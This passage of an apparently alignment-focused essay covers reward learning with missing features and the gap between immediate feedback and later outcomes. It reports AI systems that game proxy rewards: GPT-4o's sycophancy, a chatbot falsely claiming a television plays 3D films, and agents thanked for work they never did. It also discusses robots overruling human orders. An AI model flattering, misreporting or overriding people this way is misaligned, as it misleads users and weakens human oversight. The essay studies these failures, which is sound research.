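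Compactness fails if utility is simply $a + b$ and both amounts can go as far below zero as one likes. Every split of the 10 units is then worth 10, and ignoring $b$ costs nothing. What makes neglect expensive is that people usually care less about a further unit of something the more of it they have. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this through an attribute's *sensitivity*,

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

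which is roughly how much utility a unit of the shared resource buys when the robot spends it on attribute $i$. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, compactness follows under two further technical assumptions. The floor matters just as much. In the table, a rule that $b$ may never drop below 1 would have stopped the fall at 2.20. (The logarithm does some of the work here. The amount of $b$ can't go below zero, but its value can fall forever, whereas in the theorem the attribute itself has a very low floor.)

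They illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Well-being is the hardest of the four to measure, so it's the most likely to be left out of what the system maximises.

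One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything its objective doesn't mention, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. But the robot can't hold constant something it has no concept of, so in practice it would have to limit its effect on the world as a whole. In chatbot training, the penalty for drifting from the original model helps in a similar way, because it keeps the policy from reaching the highest score.

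The other remedy is for the person to keep updating the objective. In the table, the sensitivity of $a$ is $1/a$ and that of $b$ is $1/b$, so the person should reward $a$ until the two sensitivities are equal and then stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updating guarantees improvement if the robot moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources, and if the objective always covers what the person currently cares about most at the margin. If the robot also leaves everything else constant, and the person always picks the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process converges to the best possible state. All of this assumes that the person notices $b$ is running out.

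### Values that refer to someone else's model of the world

That theorem assumes the attributes are plain quantities that the person and the robot agree on. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, drops this assumption in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, which they don't observe directly but infer from what they see and hear. In statistical terms, these are *latent variables*, unobserved quantities included in a model to explain the data. People also want the things themselves to go well, not just to believe that they are going well. For example, a parent wants a missing child to be alive even if no news will ever come.

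Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a distant country, but most of the pictures don't show it. The person marks a world down only when the pictures include a news photograph of mass graves. The AI may conclude that the person objects to mass graves in the news, and then look for worlds in which the killing stays hidden. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this, since people can't foresee all the effects of an action and may not have the concepts to describe it, just as nobody in the Middle Ages could have ranked options in genetic engineering.

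To help a person, the AI has to find counterparts in its own model for the variables the person cares about, and there may not be any. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI plans with the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes about the world, but the things the person values may not be defined in a better model.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, wrote a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem* (2021), which separates several problems that readers had confused. People can't think through all the consequences of their values, and their behaviour alone doesn't reveal those values. Both problems would exist even if the person and the AI described the world identically. The mismatch between their descriptions adds a further problem. Demski's example is depression, which many people think of as one hidden condition, while many psychologists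 think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. Suppose that people want to eliminate depression, but the AI's more detailed model has only the symptoms and the links between them. It would be a mistake for the AI to go back to the cruder model, and a worse mistake to convince everybody that depression is gone.

Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that a good translation may not exist, and that the AI should then fail gracefully instead of acting on the best bad one. His proposed standard is that people should have reason to believe the AI's estimate of depression follows the truth, possibly better than their own estimate does, as a patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement above their own. Agreement with people's current estimates would be the wrong target, because the AI could achieve it by fooling them.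 Demski's standard seems right to me, but it isn't yet a method, and it depends on people being good judges of which systems to trust.

### What a genome can refer to

Evolution is an example of a training process whose signal can't be defined using the learner's concepts. Natural selection favours genomes whose carriers reproduce. Genomes build brains with innate reward circuits, which act as the evaluator while the brain learns about the world. These circuits form before the brain has learned any concepts.

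Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this severely limits what genes can make people value. To produce a fear of death directly, for example, a gene would have to wire up a circuit that becomes active when a person thinks about death. But children have to learn what death is, and the neurons that come to represent it probably differ from one brain to the next, so it is hard for genes to specify them in advance. Engineers have the same trouble with an artificial network. They may expect it to learn a concept of trees, but they can't write a program before training that will find this concept among its millions of connections.

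Turner cites people blind from birth as evidence against the objection that concepts develop in roughly the same place in everybody. Their brains organise themselves quite differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people still care about others. He concludes that genes mostly work through simple machinery that shapes learning, and he put the chance that evolution had found some way around the obstacle at only a few percent. His argument is an inference from how brains seem to learn, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

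Genes can specify responses to raw sensations because the nerves that carry them are in predictable places. A circuit attached to the retina could respond to something like a baby's face and trigger a reward. Signals from inside the body, such as hunger, are also available, and animals regulated them long before they had large brains. A simple detector, like the one for faces, can serve as a proxy until the brain has learned something better. For example, a newly hatched duckling follows the first suitable moving object it sees, which is usually its mother but sometimes a human.

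Of these cases, researchers have tested kin recognition most directly in people. Genes can't encode who a person's relatives are, but children who grow up in the same home are usually siblings, so a shared childhood could serve as the proxy that turns off sexual interest. Testing this requires unrelated people who grew up together. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found them in Taiwan, where some families used to take in a small girl as their son's future wife. These couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who first met as adults. Their marriages also had less prestige, which might explain part of the difference. But unrelated children who grew up in the same group on an Israeli kibbutz rarely married each other, even though they were free to. The aversion seems to depend on growing up together rather than on being related, although it presumably exists to prevent inbreeding.

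Critics from behaviour genetics think Turner's argument treats the mind too much as a blank slate. In twin studies, genes account for a good part of the differences in people's values, and their share tends to rise from childhood to adulthood, when one might expect upbringing to matter more. Genes also influence the structure of all brain areas, including the cortex, where most concepts are learned. Turner's reasoning also seems to imply that genes can't build spines, since they have no access to the finished spine. Yet they do build spines, because selection keeps whatever variants happen to work.

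I think the objection about spines doesn't address the claim, which is that a circuit fixed in advance can't easily find something the brain will only learn later. Genes could still build complicated things. Heritability doesn't settle the matter either, because it measures the share of variation in a population that goes along with genetic differences, not how genes have their effect. If people are born with somewhat different reward circuits, they may drift over the years towards the friends, work and beliefs that suit them, and heritability would then rise with age even if no gene referred to any belief. The critics do have a point against anyone who concludes that innate machinery must be crude or matters little. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope accept that genes may explain about half of the variation in values.

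### Noticing that something is missing

Human evaluators can do something that a genome can't, which is to step in after the learner has gone wrong and show it what it lacks. For this the learner has to notice that it lacks something. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, make use of the warning that the robot in the pushing example ignored. Their robot assumes that a person chooses a movement $\mathbf{x}$ with probability

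$$P(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(\mathbf{x})}}{\int e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(\bar{\mathbf{x}})}\, d\bar{\mathbf{x}}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights the person gives to the features, and $C_\theta(\mathbf{x})$ is the cost of the movement to someone with those weights. $\beta$ measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the weights. At $\beta = 0$ the person moves at random, and at very high $\beta$ they choose almost perfectly. Most earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate it together with $\theta$. If the person looks nearly random under every $\theta$, the robot probably lacks the feature the person cares about.

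One experiment tested this with a robot that had three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. A simulated demonstration that kept the cup close to the table gave the right weights and a high $\beta$. A real person's less tidy demonstration of the same thing also gave the right weights, but with a somewhat lower $\beta$. When the simulated demonstrator kept the cup away from a human body, which the robot had no feature for, the robot was appropriately uncertain, with its belief spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of $\beta$.

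Pushes need a faster method, because the robot has to react while it moves. It looks at how the push changed the features it knows and calculates the gentlest push that would have done the same:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

where $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the gentlest one, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which one can push, and $\lambda$ is the weight the person is assumed to give to effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down. If a push of strength 5 lowered the cup only as much as a straight push of strength 1 would have, the difference of squares is 24. Had the gentlest push been 4.9, it would be 0.99, and the estimate of $\beta$ about 24 times higher. The inefficient push was probably about something other than height.

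In one example, a person pushed a robot arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot could represent only distance to the table. With a fixed $\beta$, it learned weights that corresponded to nothing the person wanted and began to swing up and down. With an estimated $\beta$, it largely ignored the pushes and moved smoothly. It still tilted the mug, because it could detect that something was missing but had no concept of the mug's orientation.

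Bobu and colleagues point out a more basic limit. The richer the robot's set of hypotheses, the more likely it is that one of them will explain any given input reasonably well, so that the effect of the missing feature looks like a little noise. In the pushing example, a flexible model could simply learn that 60 percent of pushes go down. It would fit the data perfectly without representing anything about the woman's body. Only more varied input, such as pushes from a different chair, would reveal the omission. The large networks that companies use as reward models are extremely flexible, so I expect this kind of check to flag a missing feature much less often for them than for a robot with three features.

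### Filling the gap, and obeying in the meantime

Once a robot has noticed that it can't explain a correction, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) has it ask about the missing feature directly, rather than ask for complete demonstrations of the task and try to work out the feature from those. The person guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from right above a laptop to well off to the side. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) calls such a movement a *feature trace*. The person doesn't have to put numbers on anything. A trace only shows that the feature changes steadily in one direction, but this is still a lot of information, because any two positions on it form a comparison and a trace with 20 recorded positions contains 190 of them.

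The robot learns the new feature from a few traces, adds it to its list, and then uses the original correction to work out how much the person cares about it. In experiments with a real arm and in a user study in simulation, this took less data than learning from full demonstrations and generalized better to new situations. It works because the robot could already sense the positions of the arm and the laptop and lacked only the concept that connects them. If its sensors had been unable to detect the laptop, no number of traces would have helped. The person also has to know what is missing and be able to act it out, which is easy for distance but much harder for a concept like tact.

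Until somebody has taught it the feature, the robot needs a policy for orders that make no sense to it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a person who knows what she wants and sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot infers her preferences from her orders and may do something else if it expects her to like the result better. They measure what this gains with the *autonomy advantage*,

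$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's choice}) - R(\text{order})\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward to the person. If the robot has a correct model of her and makes the best use of it, $\Delta$ is never negative, and blind obedience is best only if she never makes mistakes.

This changes when features are missing. Suppose a robot rates three routes for moving a cup on speed and smoothness, and the routes score −1, 0 and 1 on both. No set of weights makes the middle route better than both others. The third route scores highest if the weights have a positive sum, and the first does if the sum is negative. So when the woman orders the middle route, the robot has to conclude that she made a mistake, and it overrules her. She chose that route because it keeps the cup away from her body. If the robot had a feature for distance from her body, it would have recognized her order as sensible.

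In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of them obeyed less often than they should have, and $\Delta$ could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a blindly obedient machine. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still eventually learned her preferences. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

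A robot can also test whether it is missing a feature. It uses the weights that make the person's orders most probable, so after a single order it should agree with that order if any weights would make it the best choice. For the first ten rounds, the robot obeys and checks whether it would have agreed with each order had that order been the only evidence. If it often wouldn't have, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than the ordinary robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

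Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite. In their proposal, a robot that assists someone at close quarters may dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task. The two proposals are easier to reconcile if we separate what the robot does now from what it learns for later. A push the robot can't explain is poor evidence about the weights of the features it has, so the robot shouldn't change those weights. But the push is good evidence that the person wants the arm somewhere else right now, so the robot should usually let her move it and ask her why.

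### Do large models already have the concepts?

A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing can represent far more than a robot with three features. It can discuss death, depression, tact and the Pell Grant, so one may doubt that any ordinary human value lies outside its concepts. If so, missing features are a problem of early robotics, and a modern system should need only a little feedback to learn which of its many concepts matter.

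Part of this has experimental support. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) collected people's moral ratings of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. They also collected ratings of how similar pairs of these actions were, both from people and from a range of language models, including several versions of GPT. A simple learning program then received one model's similarity scores and tried to learn by trial and error which actions people rate highly. It practised on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

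The program did better when the model's similarities were closer to the human ones. It chose higher-rated actions and made fewer choices that people had rated below 50, both during practice and on the new actions. The same held for most of the ten values the team tested, which included honesty and fairness. The exception was how difficult an action is, where a more human-like model gave no significant advantage on new actions, perhaps because difficulty depends so much on the person. In a separate simulation, the program learned more slowly with similarities that were too far from the right ones than it would have with none.

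As a control, Wynn and colleagues rewarded the program for the number of letters and other characters in the description. Human-like similarities then no longer worked best. This suggests that they help with learning human values in particular, rather than just improving learning overall.

So a learner that groups things as people do needs less feedback to learn what people value. But the experiment doesn't show which concept the program learned from the feedback. The new actions came from the same small collection as the old ones, and illegal actions in such a collection are mostly also harmful and frowned upon. A program that had learned to avoid illegal actions could therefore score well on a test of morality. Distinguishing the two concepts would require testing actions that are illegal but harmless, or legal but cruel.

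When researchers have deliberately broken such a link, having the relevant concepts available hasn't been enough. The reward models in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* received the rater's objective as an input but still failed on mismatched cases when the training data included none. Edits like those in *RewardExplainer* can reveal such a failure for a given property, but a person or another language model has to propose the property first.

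The recommendation to err on the side of too many features has the same weakness. Milli and colleagues drew each feature independently in their simulations, so an irrelevant one was soon easy to detect because it had no connection with the orders. The concepts in a language model aren't independent. Honesty, politeness and sounding confident appear together in many good answers, and feedback on those answers doesn't show which of the three led to the praise.

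## Consequences that arrive after the feedback

People usually rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. A student may thank a chatbot for advice about a loan within seconds and find out only years later that the loan was a mistake. Even a student who fully understands the advice can't rate its consequences, because they haven't happened yet. Training on such ratings substitutes an early signal for a later outcome. Medical researchers have long made the same kind of substitution, because a trial that waits for deaths takes years and a heart recording takes a day. Statisticians have worked out when this substitution is safe.

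### When an early signal can stand in for a late outcome

Let $A$ be the action (a drug or a placebo, one answer or another), $S$ the early signal and $Y$ the late outcome. As *Informed decision‐making* recounts, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that $S$ is a valid *surrogate* for $Y$ if a test for an effect on $S$ also serves as a valid test for an effect on $Y$. His main condition, leaving out the details about timing, is

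$$Y \perp A \mid S$$

In words, once we know the signal, knowing the action tells us nothing more about the outcome. If the condition holds, we can predict the effect of an action without waiting for it:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A = a] = \sum_s P(S = s \mid A = a)\; \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s]$$

The last factor doesn't mention the action, so we can estimate it from old records.

*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) gives causal conditions that together guarantee this. The action must affect the outcome only through the signal, and no unmeasured cause may influence both the action and the outcome, or both the signal and the outcome. Assigning actions at random rules out unmeasured causes of the action, but the signal and the outcome may still share one.

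Suppose that a school wants to pay pupils to attend an optional class. Half of them are keen on the subject, and so far exactly those pupils have attended. Every pupil starts from 50 marks in the exam, keenness adds 20, and the class adds 10. The old records therefore show 80 marks for pupils who attend and 50 for those who don't. Going by these records, the school would expect the average to rise from 65 to 80 if the payment brought everybody in. It would actually rise only to 70, because the newcomers aren't keen. The predicted gain is three times the real one, even though the payment affects marks only through attendance. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a more extreme case, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*, where a change can raise short-term engagement with a service while lowering the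 number of people who stay.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known medical example of a failed surrogate. Heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727. They then randomly assigned only these patients, whose early signal had already improved, to an active drug or a placebo.

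After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch reported the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused most of the excess deaths, killing 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

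A doctor who judged these drugs by the heart recordings would have kept prescribing them. The extra beats did predict death, but that doesn't mean removing them prevents it. They may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs evidently did harm in some other way that the researchers couldn't identify. Doctors had overextended the link between extra beats and death, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they have also overextended the trial's result, by applying it to kinds of heart disease that the trial never studied.

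Prentice's condition is hard to satisfy. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Economists have tried to come closer to it by using many signals together, since an effect that bypasses one of them may show up in another. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use older data to predict the late outcome from a whole set of early ones:

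$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

where $s$ is now a list of signals and $x$ describes the person beforehand. They calculate this predicted outcome for everyone in a new experiment and compare the groups. In a Californian job-training program, employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, and Athey and colleagues found that the estimate was also more precise, with a standard error 35 percent smaller.

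The method also assumes that the link between signals and outcome is the same in the new experiment as in the old data, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists as *comparability*. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) points out that nobody can check this directly when no dataset contains both the new action and its late outcome. According to the same paper, actions commonly have effects that bypass the signals.

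A user's rating of a chatbot is a surrogate in this sense, and training can make it less reliable. A medical trial tests one or two new drugs, whereas reinforcement learning searches a huge number of answers for high ratings. It will tend to find any answers that raise the rating without helping the user, even if ratings closely tracked real help in the answers people had rated before.

### Asking after the outcome

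Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose to move the verdict to a later point. Their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, first simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice and then asks for feedback. The argument for it rests on two ways of valuing a conversation. Slightly simplified, they are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

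Here $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ is the state of the world, such as what a television can really do. $EU(s, z)$ is how well things should turn out for someone who acts on that state of mind in that world. The *foresight value* takes $s$ from the user's own belief, $b(\cdot \mid z)$, which the assistant can influence through the conversation. The *hindsight value* takes $s$ from $P_W$, the estimate of a *world model*, a separate simulation of how things are and how they develop. If the conversation is not an input to the world model, the assistant's claims can't change that estimate.

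The conversation still affects the hindsight value because it influences what the user does. In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. Sets A and B can, and cost $1,807 and $1,475. Set C costs $953, and its description doesn't mention 3D. An assistant trained on immediate feedback said that all three could play 3D films, and the customer chose C. Suppose that C can't play them. The experiment scores a purchase that fails the customer's requirement at −1 and no purchase at 0. For a suitable purchase, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. Based on what the assistant told her, the customer's purchase would score 1, but it actually scores −1. Telling her that C could play 3D films raised the foresight value and lowered the hindsight value. The assistant trained with hindsight said that C's description didn't specify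 3D and recommended B, which scores 1 because it is the cheapest suitable set.

The training used simulated customers and went through these steps:

1. A customer with a fixed requirement talks to the chatbots of two stores. The chatbots can see the features of three products and the customer can't.
2. The customer thinks it over and buys one of the three products or nothing.
3. The world model reveals the outcome. With *partial hindsight* the customer gets only limited information, such as whether the purchase meets the requirement. With *oracle hindsight* the customer gets all of it.
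4. The customer says which store gave the better service.

Ordinary training leaves out the third step. Standard preference training then used 10,000 such comparisons for each kind of task, either through a reward model or directly.

In the simulated shop, ordinary training of one small model with a reward model produced almost perfect ratings (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1) but a true utility of −0.71, which means the customers would have been much better off buying nothing. Partial hindsight lowered the ratings to 0.41 and raised the true utility to 0.18.

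Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each chatbot was tested with ten people in each of ten shopping scenarios. The participants asked about features and prices, received answers the chatbots had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the service, and then buyers learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the item.

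| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first row would see no meaningful difference between the two chatbots. For the chatbot with ordinary training, immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with true utility, so they didn't help to identify which conversations had gone well.

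The outcome in this study was a single fact that the experimenters could reveal within minutes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for longer chains of cause and effect. They do show in theory that feedback after $N$ simulated steps comes close to feedback after all of them as $N$ grows, but how close depends on how much later steps count. If each step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, everything after step $N$ carries $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the total weight. Simulating fifty steps leaves out less than half a percent of the weight when $\gamma = 0.9$, but 60 percent when $\gamma = 0.99$. Feedback on a slow poison would therefore miss the illness if the simulation ended before it appeared.

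### If the simulation is wrong

The 200 people tested only the finished chatbots. All the feedback in training came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which simulated the customer and also served as the world model. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with people's in ten training scenarios, with 30 participants each. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the human majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's in 95 percent of cases. This is encouraging, but ten majority votes can't rule out errors in rarer situations, and choosing a television is among the simplest consumer decisions.

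They also replaced the world model with the small model they were training, which simulates outcomes less accurately. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 of ordinary training. They argue that a world model's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting the facts.

That removes one incentive, but the assistant still has an incentive to steer users toward options that the simulation overrates, because it scores well when they choose them. Suppose a world model simulates only the first month of a diet that damages the kidneys after five years. Simulated users lose weight and are pleased. An assistant trained on their verdicts will recommend the diet, and its account of the first month may be entirely accurate. Adding more simulated users would not change the verdict, because they would all see the same month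 without the kidney damage. The world model is now the surrogate, so it needs the same scrutiny as the heart recordings.

Leaving out part of the outcome can have a similar effect, as in a failure case that Liang and colleagues report. A customer wanted a cheap dishwasher with adjustable racks. One for $950 and another for $770 had them. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that the $950 model was the only one that met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The feedback after the purchase could confirm that the racks were adjustable, but it contained nothing about the machine that the assistant hadn't mentioned. (Outcomes that the evaluator never gets to observe are a problem of their own.)

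### Thumbs up

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in the spring of 2025. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it noticeably more *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added, among other changes, a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

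The checks before the launch didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway and completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

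The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured largely the same short-term approval that the update had rewarded. Passing the trial was therefore poor evidence that this approval indicated good behavior. But the case doesn't show how much of the damage came from rewarding thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said that several changes may have contributed together, and published no experiment that separated them. It also defended the ratings, saying they are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

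### Polite thanks for failed help

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied a small language model that kept learning from users' reactions for weeks. Each day the model tried 30 shopping tasks in a simulated online store, and a simulated user reacted in words to each attempt. A second, fixed model read these reactions, and every night the shopping model trained on the attempts that seemed to have pleased the user. Before training, the shopping model scored about 13 out of 100 on test tasks. When it learned from the true outcomes instead of users' reactions, it reached about 62 within a week and stayed there.

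One version of the reader mistook politeness for approval. In a typical case, the model had bought nothing, the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, and the reader gave the attempt the top score. Three of the five runs with this reader trained on one to three such failures on the first night. They fell to between 0 and 3 points the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57. Each run had so few lessons on its first night that one bad lesson could make up most of its training. Of the 20 runs that used some version of the reader, seven trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 3 points or below.

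Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. After two weeks, four of the five runs with it were between 53 and 60. But clear verdicts are rare, and these runs got about two lessons a day, compared with about twenty for training on true outcomes. By day 60 they had dropped to between 9 and 22, although very few of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why they dropped.

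In a customer-service simulation, even a perfect reading of the customers' reactions wouldn't have helped, because they couldn't see the database where the agent was supposed to change their bookings. They sincerely thanked it for changes it hadn't made. Eighty percent of the accepted lessons came from failed attempts. After training, the larger of the two models tested completed 4 percent of its test tasks, down from 23 percent. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13 percent, so bad lessons can't fully explain the drop.

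The models are tiny, and all the users were simulated. In the store, a run that "collapsed" had mostly stopped buying anything. Kongsilp also wrote the instructions for the polite users, and designed the last reader after seeing the earlier one fail on them. The experiment still separates two problems that are easy to confuse. A better reader can stop mistaking courtesy for satisfaction, but it can't get information that the users don't have.

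### Waiting for the real outcome

One way to get that information is to ask people again later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation right after it ends and then monitors for a related event. For example, if someone discussed travel plans and a booking confirmation later arrives by email, the extension prompts them to reconsider their rating. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations from eight people and collected follow-ups on 71. Participants changed their ratings of trust and relevance the most, and most changes in trust were downward. They usually attributed these changes to something they had since checked, such as an outside source.

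The study is exploratory, and its statistical evidence on trust is weak ($p = 0.045$, and trust was one of several ratings measured). It does show the difficulties of collecting delayed feedback. Even volunteers gave a second opinion on only 39 percent of the conversations. The extension has to follow people's browsing and email to know when to ask, so Gebreegziabher and colleagues keep the browsing history on the user's computer and ask permission before each upload. A confirmation email is also weak evidence of the chatbot's influence, since the person may have ignored it and booked what they already planned to.

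Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that every provider should offer at least one optional mode trained directly for users' long-term well-being, measured by outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards their goals. They compare such a mode to a good mentor, who will sometimes say what a protégé doesn't want to hear.

They recognise that this creates a *credit assignment* problem: many replies and other events precede any late outcome, so it's hard to tell which of them caused it. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about $16/d^2$ people in each group to detect an effect of $d$ standard deviations. If a year of better advice raised well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, a trial would need 1,600 people per group to detect it. If a single reply contributed 0.01 standard deviations, the trial would need 160,000 per group, and the result would still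 take a year to come in. Training tends to drift back to thumbs-up ratings because each takes only a second.

Another objection is that a company should not decide what is good for people. Anderson and colleagues respond that users should choose the mode and pick a role for the assistant, from a concierge who only carries out requests to a coach who challenges the user. The assistant should give reasons when it disagrees, and the user should be able to overrule it. This avoids the crudest kind of paternalism. But somebody still has to decide what counts as well-being in training, and a user who agrees to a coach may know little about what it is optimising.

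### Customs and slow poison

People had to cope with late consequences long before anyone ran trials or simulations. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that customs can adapt to effects that no individual could trace. His best-known example is bitter cassava, a root that feeds many people in the tropics but contains substances that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink and let the fibre and starch stand for about two more days before baking them.

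A cook could save time by only boiling the roots. Boiling removes most of the bitter taste and usually prevents immediate sickness, so from everything she could notice in the first weeks, the extra work would seem pointless. But the remaining cyanide causes thyroid disease and nerve damage over years. Taste and digestion are her surrogates, and the shortcut improves them without making the food safe.

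She probably wouldn't learn of the danger from her own family's health either. Suppose the shortcut causes serious illness in 1 percent of people each year, and the full process in 0.1 percent. Over five years, a family of six would have a 74 percent chance of seeing no case with the shortcut and a 97 percent chance with the full process, so even a cook who kept records could hardly tell the two methods apart.

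Henrich's answer is that people mostly cook as their elders did and tend to imitate families who are doing well. If healthier families have slightly more imitators, or more surviving children, the full process spreads without anyone knowing why it works. Evidence that no single family could gather then builds up across the population, though perhaps slowly. If each generation raises the odds of careful processing by 20 percent, the custom needs about 24 generations, or roughly 600 years, to go from a tenth of the families to nine tenths. With a 2 percent advantage it needs more than 200 generations. Habits that do nothing can also spread with the custom, as can habits that do harm too slowly or too rarely to affect who copies whom.

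A custom also fits the place where it developed. The Portuguese took cassava from South America to Africa centuries ago without the Amazonian ways of preparing it, and Henrich points out that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem there. Missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. African farmers developed effective methods, such as long soaking and fermentation. Outbreaks of konzo, a paralysis of the legs linked to badly processed cassava, have often come when drought or war led people to shorten methods they knew. Cooks also generally know that raw bitter cassava is dangerous, so ordinary experience with sudden poisoning could explain part of the custom. Copying is needed mainly to explain the steps that remove the remaining cyanide, which causes harm slowly.

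Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on a small scale in *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology*. Participants had to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by sliding four weights along its spokes. They worked in chains of five people, with 14 chains in each of two conditions. Each person had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds.

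Two things make such a wheel fast. For a balanced wheel of mass $m$ that rolls on an axle of radius $r$ and descends by a height $h$, the final speed $v$ follows from

$$v^2 = \frac{2gh}{1 + I/(mr^2)}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The moment of inertia $I$ measures how hard it is to get the wheel spinning, and it shrinks as the weights move towards the centre. But a wheel that is off balance in the right direction gets a push at the start. The best design has to combine the two, and few people would work that out in five attempts.

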